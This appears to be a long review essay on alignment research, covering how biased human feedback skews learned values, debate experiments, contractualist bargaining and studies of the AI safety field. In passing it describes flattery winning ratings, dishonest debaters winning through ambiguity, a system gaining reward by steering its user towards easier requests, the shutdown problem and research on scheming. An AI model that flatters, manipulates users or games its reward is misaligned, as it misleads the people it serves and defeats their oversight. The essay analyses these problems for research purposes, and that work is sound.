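Confusing the first two explanations does no harm if b is the same for all her choices. Engineers can set b to 1 and compare her choices. If she picks another option over B 88 per cent of the time, its advantage over B is twice as large as A's. But b probably varies, because a rater may judge recipes consistently and computer programs badly. A 73 per cent majority could then reflect a small difference between two recipes and a large one between two programs. A system that assumed a single b would treat the two differences as equal.

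The third explanation reverses what she wants. Engineers rule it out by assuming that b is positive, which is reasonable for most everyday choices. But people can also make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose an honest answer is 1 unit better than a flattering one, but flattery sways raters as if it were worth 2 units. With b = 1, they choose the flattering answer 73 per cent of the time, so the model scores it as the better one. Collecting more ratings would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

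Boltzmann rationality also implies that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available. If someone chooses A over B 73% of the time, adding an option C may take choices from both but should leave the ratio at about 2.7 to 1. Voudouris and colleagues point out that irrelevant alternatives do shift people's preferences between the other options, an effect that psychologists have documented but the standard model rules out.

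### Inferring values from biased behaviour

One remedy is to give the machine a model of the mistakes people make. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built models of people as biased planners and used them to infer a person's preferences and planning biases at the same time. One of these biases is hyperbolic discounting, which makes people give too much weight to immediate rewards.

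Suppose a reward worth V after t days feels like V / (1 + t) now. Eating a doughnut gives a woman a reward worth 6 immediately, while eating a salad gives her one worth 10 the next day, when she feels better. In the shop, the doughnut feels worth 6 and the salad 10 / 2 = 5, so she buys the doughnut. Three days earlier, the doughnut felt worth 6 / 4 = 1.5 and the salad 10 / 5 = 2, so she planned to buy the salad. A noisy-choice model fitted to her daily doughnut purchases implies that she values doughnuts more. A model that allows for discounting could also explain why she takes a longer way home to avoid the shop.

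Correcting for people's biases when inferring their values works only if the list of biases is right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that any such list depends on what psychologists currently know, and that a missing bias would lead to wrong inferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that a machine cannot instead learn both the biases and the values from behaviour alone.

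A person can be modelled as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases. Even if a machine already knew what she would do in every situation, so that further observation could not help, any reward function would fit her behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. The proof is short, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and just produces the behaviour.

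Scientists normally deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, some absurd explanations do very well:

- She wants nothing and acts out a fixed routine.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and does it.
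- She wants to avoid exactly what she does at each moment, and always picks the worst option.

A few extra instructions turn a description of her behaviour into any of these explanations. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than that description. A sensible explanation, such as that she values her health but discounts the future, also has to distinguish her wants from her biases, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue makes it longer. Reversing both the reward function and the planner produces the same behaviour and adds hardly any length. This generalises the case where b and d are both −1.

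A wrong guess about the reward function could do a lot of damage, because whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes the loss at least half the maximum possible.

The argument about simplicity is less secure than the basic result, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined satisfactorily. They do not conclude that values are unknowable, but that a machine needs normative assumptions about a person's wants or planning, which observation cannot supply. They point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions. Cognitive scientists could help identify them.

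### Mistakes that save effort

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose one such assumption, based on the theory of resource rationality, which holds that many apparent mistakes come from making good use of limited time and mental effort. Habits, for example, save people the effort of planning. A machine could assume that most human errors are of this kind, and give more weight to choices people made after longer thought. This would count against the explanation that someone always picks the worst option, because reliably finding the worst option takes as much effort as finding the best.

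Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered resource rationality and doubted that it would help. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply and that it assumed people have roughly the same goals as evolution. The second objection applies mainly to theories that explain biases as adaptations to an ancestral environment. It applies less to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who appeal mostly to the limits on a person's own thinking.

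They also say only that resource rationality "may" avoid the problem. This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, who proved that behaviour has to be supplemented by some assumption. Experiments can help determine whether resource rationality is true enough to rely on, but no record of behaviour could establish it without further assumptions about what people want.

### Testing the people who judge

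Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell made a similar appeal before the workshop. In "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019), they argued that training AI to do what people want requires experiments on people. They concentrated on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides who is right. The method depends on people judging such arguments well. Researchers can test whether they do by having people play the debaters until AI systems are good enough to take that role.

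*Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda for UK AISI's alignment fund, describes studies at OpenAI in 2020 in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Researchers then proposed a form of cross-examination to deal with the ambiguity, but more recent experiments with human debaters have not used it. UK AISI asks researchers to test it again, and to test a newer form of debate that theorists designed to avoid some arguments with hidden flaws and that nobody has tried on people. The OpenAI results are good evidence for Irving and Askell's argument, because the weaknesses depended on how debaters and judges behave.

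The fund also asks whether training would improve if raters reported how confident they were, had more time, discussed their answers or pooled their judgements. If three raters are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority judgement is right 78 per cent of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 70 per cent when they all make the same mistakes. Discussion could help them share information, or it could spread one person's error to the others.

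*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) identifies a similar difficulty with using AI systems to do alignment research. It argues that human approval is not a sign of correctness on tasks that are hard for people to supervise, and that existing methods, including debate, have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share errors.

The agenda assumes that each output has a true quality, which people could in principle discover even if raters cannot see it immediately. The workshop's organisers might question this assumption. It is plausible for a computer program that either runs or doesn't, but less plausible for advice about how to live, where two careful people may disagree without either making a mistake. The experiments could therefore show how to correct biased feedback without settling what AI systems should be aligned with.

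### Values as more than preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues address that question directly. *Philosophical Studies*, the journal that published Thornley's and Gallow's papers, published their article in 2025. They criticise a group of views that they call preferentism:

- People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility.
- A system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
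- A system aligned with many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

A preference shows which option someone ranks higher, but not why. A machine that has data only on which of two papers a reader prefers can't determine whether she chose it for its clarity or its originality, and may choose badly for her next time. People's preferences can also have gaps of the kind Thornley described. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure country without political freedom.

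Standard reward functions also can't easily represent the value of keeping a promise. They give each state and action a score and add up the scores, but the value of keeping a promise depends on what someone said earlier. Designers can get around this only by recording the promise in the description of the state.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The person deciding whether to emigrate first evaluates each country for freedom and for security. She then tries to weigh the two values against each other, which may leave the countries unranked. Finally, she decides using whatever ranking she has. This keeps her reasons separate from her choice but makes inference harder, because a model with more hidden stages can fit the same behaviour in more ways.

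They accept that decisions alone may reveal too little. They suggest drawing on language models, which have learned from text how people use words such as "helpful" and "honest". This would add information, although what people write about honesty may not show how much they would give up for it.

Values also vary with context and over time, but in an assistance game, what the person wants is usually fixed and the machine has to discover it. A simple improvement would be to give the system a different reward function for each context. But if it gets a reward of 10 for an easy request and 6 for a hard one, and adds up rewards across contexts, it gains 4 by persuading its user to ask for something easier.

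Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat the shutdown problem as a special case in which the new context never provides any reward. They adapt Thornley's idea of incomplete preferences, so that the system ranks outcomes within a given sequence of contexts but has no preference between sequences. They concede that it is unclear how to build such a system at scale.

A related problem is that a chatbot could satisfy its users by changing what they want. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk and Summerfield argue that as systems become more personal, designers have to balance people's immediate well-being against their long-term autonomy. Data on which answers users like would not settle how to strike this balance, because users can like an answer that makes them more dependent.

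Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that each AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms. They still think learned rewards are appropriate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against price. They note that the raters who train language models often answer limited questions, such as how well a response follows instructions. In that respect, current practice is closer to their proposal than the theory behind that practice suggests.

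A defender of preferences could reply that people will negotiate according to their preferences, so preferences re-enter at a later stage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would probably answer that people can agree on what a good assistant does while wanting very different things for themselves. They don't claim to have refuted preferentism, and they say they kept their arguments brief to cover many topics.

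### Bargaining with limited resources

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find norms that people with different values could agree on. Contractualism is the view that people should act on principles they would all accept under fair conditions. Real agreements take time and money, so Levine and colleagues want AI systems to approximate them, as they believe humans already do. A system could save effort by simulating a negotiation, reusing an old result or settling many cases at once.

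| | Settle one case | Settle how much each person's welfare counts | Settle on a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| People negotiate | A citizens' assembly considers the case | A health body decides how to share resources | A legislature negotiates a law |
| The system simulates a negotiation | It predicts what those affected would accept | It works out how much concern for others an act would imply | It imagines what would happen if everyone followed the rule |
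| The system reuses an earlier result | It follows a precedent | It applies agreed weights | It applies an agreed rule |

Levine and colleagues compare arrangements using a measure from the mathematician John Nash, which multiplies together what each person gains compared with having no agreement. Suppose one arrangement gives two people gains of 4 and 4, and another gives them 9 and 1. The second has the larger total (10 against 8), but the first has the larger product (16 against 9), so Nash's measure favours the more equal arrangement.

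The system then subtracts a penalty for the effort of finding the arrangement. A simple rule that leads to the unequal arrangement with a penalty of 1 scores 9 − 1 = 8. A simulated negotiation that finds the equal one with a penalty of 5 scores 16 − 5 = 11, so the system should simulate. If everyone's gains were half as large, the products would fall from 9 and 16 to 2.25 and 4. The rule would then score 1.25 and the simulation −1, so the system should follow the rule.

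Subtracting the cost removes one advantage of Nash's measure, which is that it picks the same arrangement whatever units are used for each person's gains. If we halve the numbers for the first person's gains, the products become 8 and 4.5, and the equal arrangement still wins. But after subtracting costs, the simulation scores 3 and the rule 3.5, so the system would now follow the rule although nothing about the people has changed. The system would need a common scale for everyone's welfare, which is hard to justify. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one of several ways to express their idea, so another version might avoid this problem.

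Bargaining also favours people who can do without an agreement. If two people are dividing 10 units and would each get nothing without an agreement, Nash's solution gives each of them 5. If one of them would get 4 without an agreement, that person gets 7 and the other 3. Levine and colleagues exclude agreements that involve deception, manipulation or coercion, but this doesn't remove advantages people had before the negotiation. They add that researchers could use the same approach with a different moral ideal, such as maximising overall well-being.

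Finally, a system that simulates a negotiation needs information about what each person would gain from the result, which brings back the problem of inferring values that Armstrong and Mindermann described. Levine and colleagues allow for uncertainty about people's gains, and their formula favours gathering information when the benefit outweighs the effort. That helps if the system can interpret what people say and do. They also ran an experiment in which prompts steered a language model towards less effortful or more careful ways of deciding. This shows that a model can switch between methods, but not that it would correctly predict what real people would accept.

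### What researchers think of studying people

In *Studying People to Study AI* (August 2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues gave evidence of why research on people is less common than the workshop's organisers would like. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly among people who had attended the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI. Of those surveyed, 32 worked mainly on technical questions, 26 on AI in its social setting, 25 on governance and 10 on ethical or other normative questions. About 71 per cent were academics.

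All the groups valued research with human participants more than they practised it. Respondents also rated how useful different methods would be for studying four risks, including skill erosion and human extinction. Researchers who study AI in society rated methods involving people 0.74 points higher, on average, than methods such as automated benchmarks. Technical researchers also favoured them, but the advantage was 0.32 points smaller. The advantage was also 0.33 points smaller for future risks, which matters for alignment in particular because many alignment researchers worry most about systems that do not exist yet.

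The practical barriers were the largest. On a scale from 0 to 4, lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. One interviewee had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000, while another estimated that a computational paper costs under $1,000. Doubts about whether human methods are useful or robust averaged 1.2.

Technical researchers were less familiar with the methods and collaborated least with other disciplines. They rated uncertainty about how to use the methods at 1.9, compared with 0.87 among researchers who study AI in society. Some interviewees described pressure from supervisors. One doctoral student planned to include the questions they cared about while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another researcher, who wanted recognition as a theorist, feared that colleagues would dismiss studies of people as "'woman' research".

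Some of the doubts are reasonable. Interviewees criticised existing studies for poor controls and vague measures of concepts such as trust. Companies also update their models so often that a slow study may describe a system nobody uses any more. Bo and colleagues warn against "human-washing", which means adding participants to a study to make it look valid without the necessary rigour. Their best argument for doing more research with human participants comes from explainable AI. Researchers there assumed that explanations would help people work with AI systems, but experiments showed that explanations can lead people to rely too much on the systems and make worse decisions.

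The survey participants attended an interdisciplinary conference, so they are probably more open to other methods than most machine learning researchers, and those who agreed to an interview may be more open still. Bo and colleagues, who all have experience of research on people, think the true divide is probably larger than the one they measured, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from the survey.

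They also list UK AISI's alignment fund among grants aimed mainly at technical safety. That is only partly fair, because the fund has a cognitive science section in which UK AISI requests experiments with human raters and debaters. In 2025, UK AISI offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million and invited cognitive scientists to apply. Based on the interviewee's estimate of what computational papers cost, even the smallest grant would pay for many of them, but the abandoned study would have needed a much larger grant.

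### After the workshop

The Cognitive Science Society (2026) met in Rio de Janeiro from 22 to 25 July, and the proceedings include the proposal, *The cognitive science of AI alignment* (2026). The planned speakers included Sydney Levine, on resource-rational contractualism, and Goodman, who worked on both the proposal and the work on biased planners. There appears to be no public account of the session, so it is hard to say whether it changed anyone's research.

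Before the conference, three of the organisers had already published their position online in a paper with Marie Buhl and Irving, who was by then UK AISI's chief scientist. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, names five weaknesses in human supervision: biased judgement, conflicting values, limited attention, difficulty imagining what would have happened otherwise, and lack of expertise.

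UK AISI had been recruiting from other fields for some time. In October 2025 it held a conference with the research organisation FAR.AI to interest outside experts in alignment. Irving's talk there was published as *bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*. Funding and invitations may not be enough if the newcomers lack a shared theory. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) reports that computer scientists and social scientists at another workshop most often named insufficient theory of human-AI interaction as the barrier to progress. Relevant findings are scattered across several disciplines.

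Cognitive scientists also need somewhere to publish such work, and the Alignment Journal currently excludes their field from its scope. Machine learning conferences are one alternative. Shen, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) have scheduled a full-day workshop, *NeurIPS 2026 Workshop on Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems*, for 11 December. It covers alignment between people and AI systems that change each other, and Levine co-authored one of the listed contributions.

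## How social scientists and philosophers of science judge the field

Social scientists and philosophers of science have studied how researchers in alignment and AI safety meet, whom they write with, which harms they treat as part of their work and how they support their claims. Their judgements bear more on the standing of the whole field than on any single result, unlike those of referees, who judge one paper at a time.

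### The safety community as an epistemic culture

"Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety", published by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues in the journal First Monday in April 2024, examines how people who work on AI safety formed a community and how they keep it going. The five worked at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. According to the centre's notice for a talk on the research while it was in progress, Ahmed had earlier done field research in Beijing on how companies and the government were building China's social credit system, so she came to AI safety from outside.

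An epistemic culture is the set of practices by which a community produces knowledge and decides what counts as knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one community with a culture of its own. Some members came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Others came through longtermism, which treats protecting the long-term future as a moral priority, or through the study of existential risk. The study examines four of the community's activities:

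- building the community online, through forums and career advice
- forecasting how AI will develop
- writing research papers on AI safety
- running prize competitions

Ahmed and colleagues think these activities reinforce one another. They imagine a computer science student who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about the future of humanity and decides to make a career of reducing AI risks. She takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums in her spare time. Most of the people who advise her or recommend papers to her would already share her concern. Members of the community also work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas reach people who have never visited the forums.

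Funding also helped the community. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through the FTX Future Fund, which closed after his exchange went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues observed that the community was still thriving without the fund.

Ahmed and four co-authors worry about how the community combines moral convictions with claims of knowledge, and about the influence those claims now have on policy. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) calls their study an ethnography and summarises it more sharply, as describing a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture. The summary warrants some caution because Navaie's bibliography gives the wrong first names for all four of Ahmed's co-authors.

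A study of this kind can show how a belief spreads and whom people trust, but not whether the belief is true. The validity of Turner and colleagues' theorem about staying switched on does not depend on what its readers think of effective altruism. The study does affect how much weight an outsider should give to agreement within the field. If fifty researchers call a risk serious but all first met the argument on the same forum, their agreement is closer to one independent judgment than to fifty.

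Ahmed and colleagues also had no comparison group, and they chose not to examine the neighbouring AI ethics community in depth. Mathematicians have close networks, online discussions and prizes too, so it is hard to say whether AI safety is unusually closed or just young and small.

Direct replies from the field are hard to find. When someone shared the paper's abstract and introduction on a forum that many safety researchers use, the only substantive comment was that the text was hard to read and its main takeaway was hard to identify. The commenter did not dispute the findings.

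### Why researchers work outside peer review

Safety researchers have explained why they work the way they do, though not in response to Ahmed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* collects several of these explanations. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which the article treats as part of the problem. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI, with recipients including non-profits, universities and individual researchers. A small circle of like-minded donors also pays for many of the programmes that train newcomers.

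The most common reason was speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a very long time in a field that changes so quickly. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, said it was much easier to take on people he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet.

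David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, reported three other reasons in 2023. Researchers outside universities told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy to write them and nobody wanted to.

Speed is a good reason to skip a conference, and it is why researchers throughout machine learning now post preprints first. But anyone can read and criticise a preprint, so speed doesn't explain why a researcher would want to hear only from colleagues. The first reason on Krueger's list does explain this, and by giving it Krueger comes close to admitting that the field is insular. The attitudes of other academics are also a barrier. Krueger said that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared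 their suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

Transformer gives two examples of how isolation may affect the quality of research. First, some specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability avoid the established venues and so reinvent existing methods. Second, a group of researchers compared work on "scheming", in which an AI system hides its real goals, with experiments fifty years ago that tried to teach language to apes. In those experiments, scientists who hoped for a result read too much into the animals' behaviour. The group noted that most of the papers on scheming came from a small set of overlapping authors who already believed very capable AI was near. The group still wanted stricter evidence because it took the risk seriously.

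A specialist can look up whether an interpretability method is new, and a sceptic can test whether a model's apparent scheming persists when the instructions change. These are better grounds for doubting a piece of work than its author's friendships, because a reader can check them.

Bias can also lead research to understate the dangers of AI. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Safety research may therefore exaggerate dangers in some sources and understate them in others, and there is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out.

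### Measuring the gap between safety and ethics

AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability, transparency and the harms that existing systems do to people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures how separately its researchers work from those in AI safety. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard false matches, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

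Each paper received a score:

score = safety keywords found / (safety keywords found + ethics keywords found)

A score of 1 means pure safety and 0 means pure ethics. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75 and counts as mixed. Roytburg and Miller scored authors the same way, by adding up their papers.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
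| All authors | 46.5% | 35.1% | 18.3% |
| Authors with at least two papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

They then drew a co-authorship network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Their main finding is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one camp. The figure is 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers.

This seems hard to reconcile with the table, in which half of these authors are mixed, but the three percentages suggest an explanation. If 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations are with each other, there are about 2.8 collaborations within safety for every one across the divide. The ethics figure gives about 2.1 in the same way. Together, 4.9 out of every 5.9 collaborations are within a field, or 83 per cent, so the calculation seems to have only two categories. Roytburg and Miller must either have left out the mixed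 authors or assigned each of them to one side. If they left them out, the headline figure omits the people most likely to work across the divide.

The remaining separation is large. If the 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors had chosen collaborators without regard to camp, only about half of their collaborations would have been within the same camp. But researchers normally write with others who work on the same subject. Specialists in machine translation and in image recognition probably also write mostly within their own specialty, and without figures for such pairs of fields, nobody can say whether this gap is unusual.

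Roytburg and Miller also measured how co-authorship connects safety and ethics researchers. Two researchers who have written together are one step apart, and two who only share a co-author are two steps apart. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other. This is somewhat lower than the 21.5 per cent Roytburg and Miller expected when they kept the same network but assigned the safety and ethics labels at random.

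Their claim that the connection depends on a few people is weaker. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest routes between the camps, but the figure is still 52.9 per cent when the camp labels are assigned at random. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people in the network as a whole have a great many co-authors.

Roytburg and Miller suggest that two disputes keep the camps apart. Ethics researchers argue that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from people whom AI is harming now, while engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusion are too general to build into a model. However, co-authorship records cannot show why researchers did not write together.

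The study also can't show whether the camps learn from each other, since a safety researcher might read every important paper on fairness without writing one. Above all, co-authorship doesn't indicate whether a paper is right. The study also doesn't test Ahmed's charge directly, because it excludes preprints and forum posts, where much of the community she described circulates its work. For example, an alignment researcher who publishes only on LessWrong doesn't appear in the network.

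Roytburg and Miller propose benchmarks that test a model for both fairness and resistance to misuse, conference tracks with reviewers from both AI safety and AI ethics, and an exchange of methods. For instance, auditors looking for bias could use interpretability tools from safety research, and safety researchers could use ethicists' methods for involving the public in design.

### Whether safety means all harm or only catastrophe

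In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who co-edited the special issue on AI safety, question where the field's boundary lies and compare three ways of defining it. On the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field is mainly or only about catastrophes that future systems might cause. On the Engineering Conception, it is a branch of safety engineering, so a project belongs if it uses methods such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

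Harding and Kirk-Giannini think most safety researchers would accept the first definition if asked but often work by one of the others. They cite definitions and mission statements as evidence. For example, an influential 2021 paper defined machine learning safety research as work to make the technology more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". The Alignment Forum's mission statement justifies the forum mainly by the danger that powerful, misaligned AI poses to civilisation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also quote Ahmed and colleagues, who found that practitioners are generally interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events.

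These examples show that some prominent people and organisations use the narrower definition, but not how common that usage is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini did not count definitions across a sample of papers, and a mission statement may not accurately describe what people work on. The mixed titles in the 2026 AAAI alignment track suggest that at least one venue applies a broad definition.

Their main argument is about which definition people ought to adopt. They say a good definition should explain what the field's central projects have in common, and that using it should help reduce harm.

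The Catastrophic Conception does badly on the first test because most technical safety research experiments on existing models. A language model can write hate speech and explain how to make a bomb because its training text contained such material, and a single technique may prevent both. The Engineering Conception leaves out work that nearly everyone counts as AI safety, including Bostrom's arguments about what intelligent agents would want and Thornley's theorems about shutdown.

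For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first sets its priorities purely by how much harm a project can be expected to prevent. The other two do the same, but one considers only catastrophes and the other considers only engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the first community would prevent the most harm.

This conclusion follows almost automatically, because they stipulate that the first community chooses whatever works best. Adopting a wider definition doesn't make real researchers good at comparing a bias audit with a proof about shutdown. Specialisation can also be useful. Cancer researchers don't deny that heart disease kills people, and a doctor who wanted to reduce deaths would have no reason to merge the two specialisms.

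The stronger part of their case concerns gatekeeping. If two teams ran the same experiment on a current model, only the team that mentioned future systems in its introduction would be doing safety research under the narrow definition. Readers would then be sorting papers by their authors' beliefs instead of their results. The Safety Conception also goes by aims, so it does not remove this problem entirely. Under it, a theorem about self-trusting programs would count as AI safety if someone at MIRI proved it, but not if a logician proved it out of curiosity.

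AI safety, defined as reducing harm, also covers less of AI ethics than it first appears to. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that many questions about power, legitimacy and justice are not about reducing harm, so research on them falls outside AI safety. One example is research on whether an automated court would be illegitimate even if it never made a mistake.

They recommend that researchers on social harms and on catastrophic harms publish in the same venues, that AI companies not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders support safety work that does not mention catastrophe. They also recommend that political discussions about AI safety include experts on both kinds of harm.

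### Dung's argument about values

Dung's *Values in science and AI alignment research* examines the experimental side of the field, such as training language models on human ratings and testing whether the training can remove bad behaviour, but not formal or conceptual work. Although some researchers say alignment is not yet a mature science with agreed theories and methods, Dung thinks parts of it are already unified enough for philosophers of science to study, because researchers investigate a shared set of techniques, make general claims about cause and effect, and build on each other's results.

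His argument is about non-epistemic values, meaning ethical and political ones, as opposed to values such as accuracy and simplicity that help scientists find the truth. Everyone accepts that ethical values influence which subjects scientists study. The dispute among philosophers is over whether they also enter into designing studies and interpreting results. Dung takes it for granted that they do, and argues in four steps:

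1. Some sciences depend on values more than others. A science does so strongly if it involves a high risk of errors that matter directly to society, and if its central claims have values built into their terms.
2. Experimental alignment research meets both conditions.
3. Researchers in the field usually do not say which value judgements they have made, and have no systematic method for making them.
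4. This threatens both the reliability of the research and its benefit to society.

The condition about errors comes from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Suppose releasing a harmful system would do 99 times as much damage as holding back a safe one. A researcher who wants to minimise the expected damage should then call a system safe only if its chance of being harmful is below 1 per cent. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50 per cent. An experiment can at best provide the probability, and the researcher needs a value judgement to decide how low it has to be.

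The condition about terms comes from Anna Alexandrova, who studies the science of well-being. She calls an empirical claim "mixed" if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgement. Suppose new training makes a chatbot refuse 60 out of 100 medical questions instead of 30. Someone who worries about dangerous advice will say the chatbot has become more aligned, and someone who worries about patients without a doctor will say it has become less aligned, even though they agree about every answer it gave.

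One objection is that researchers only study how to reach a target that somebody else has chosen. They could state their results conditionally, for instance "if crowdworkers' ratings are a good measure of harmlessness, this method makes a model more harmless". Dung accepts that this may be possible in principle but says researchers don't consistently do it. None of the abstracts of the experimental papers he discusses identifies an assumption as ethical or presents the conclusions as depending on one.

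The third step in Dung's argument, his accusation against the field, depends on how researchers write their papers. Dung acknowledges that confirming it would take a comprehensive literature review, which he did not carry out. His main example is also less damaging than it could be. The Anthropic researchers who trained an assistant to be "helpful and harmless" in 2022 said openly that they had let crowdworkers interpret both words, and that ethical, legal and cultural expertise would help to decide how an AI should behave. A careful reader can restate their results as results about crowdworkers. Dung fairly complains that the main claims omit this qualification, but his complaint is about presentation.

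A hidden value judgement matters more when people disagree about it. Betley and colleagues counted answers saying that AI should enslave humans as misaligned, which hardly anyone would dispute. Medical researchers make a similar judgement when they report that patients got better. Hiding the judgement does damage in cases like the medical chatbot, where reasonable people would draw the line in different places.

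Dung's claim that alignment depends on values more than most machine learning does also rests partly on how alignment is defined. He grants that some other machine learning research, such as work on systems that help with parole decisions, depends on values just as strongly. But he says that such research often overlaps with alignment, because making a system fair means making it match an ethical ideal. If the most value-laden parts of machine learning count as alignment, then alignment will inevitably seem especially value-laden. Much of the research that Roytburg and Miller classified as ethics would also be alignment research under this definition.

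Formal work probably escapes the third step, though Dung doesn't discuss this. A theorem is already a conditional statement, so a reader who thinks robots should serve society, not one person, can accept the proofs about the off-switch game and still reject the goal it gives the robot. The value judgement comes later, when someone says the theorem shows how to make AI safe.

Dung argues that researchers should state their most important and controversial value assumptions and check whether their results would change under others. He also wants people outside the field to examine these assumptions, including ethicists and members of citizens' panels, in which a representative group of the public hears from experts and then deliberates. He would not let the panels dictate to researchers, many of whom entered the field because of moral beliefs that the public may not share. He calls for more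 public funding because much of the leading research takes place at companies that profit from AI. He fears "alignment washing", in which a company supports safety research for its reputation but avoids any result that would reduce its income. Alignment research would still depend on value judgments after these changes, but so do toxicology and medical research, whose practitioners are still regarded as scientists.

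### A code of norms for alignment research

Navaie, of Lancaster University, published a code of conduct for safety and alignment research in July 2026. Most AI researchers try to show what a system can do, and report its average performance. Navaie argues that alignment researchers have to show that a system will not do something, even when people try to make it, and that the rare worst case matters more than the average. The 0.1 per cent of cases that a system fails on a test are therefore more informative than its score of 99.9 per cent. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power already think this way, and the code borrows from them and from the open science movement.

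It has eight principles. Navaie did not apply them to work outside alignment, so the last column below is an estimate based partly on Navaie's description of normal practice in AI research.

| Principle | What it requires | Would an ordinary academic paper comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Radical transparency | Register hypotheses in advance and release code, data and models before publication, unless this would be dangerous | Seldom in full; code often appears, but late |
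| Comprehensive integrity | Report failures, funding and conflicts of interest, and keep tamper-evident records | Partly; many papers disclose funding, few keep such records |
| Evidence-proportional claims | Make no claim stronger than the measured support for it | Often in part |
| Reproducibility and adversarial verification | Get at least one independent, hostile replication of any major safety claim | Rarely |
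| Stewardship of artefacts | Give datasets and models permanent identifiers and maintain them | Sometimes |
| Institutionalised scepticism | Have critics try to break the result and publish what they find | Rarely, outside security research |
| Reflexive uncertainty accounting | Keep an up-to-date register of what is unknown, with numbers | Almost never |
| Epistemic hygiene | Label conjecture as conjecture and invite audits from other disciplines | The labelling usually, the audits rarely |

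Most good computer science papers would fail at least three of the code's standards. Journals almost never ask a second team to repeat the work. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI followed the code more closely than most journals do, because it published what the critics wrote.

The full code applies only to claims used to justify releasing a system or making policy. For early conceptual work, authors have to label conjectures, disclose conflicts of interest and keep a simple list of uncertainties. A philosophy paper such as "Cheating Death in Damascus" would nearly comply already, since it states openly which parts of its theory are missing. Ordinary experimental papers need an analysis plan, a full report of the results and replication materials. A claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk also needs an independent check and a report from critics who tried to refute it.

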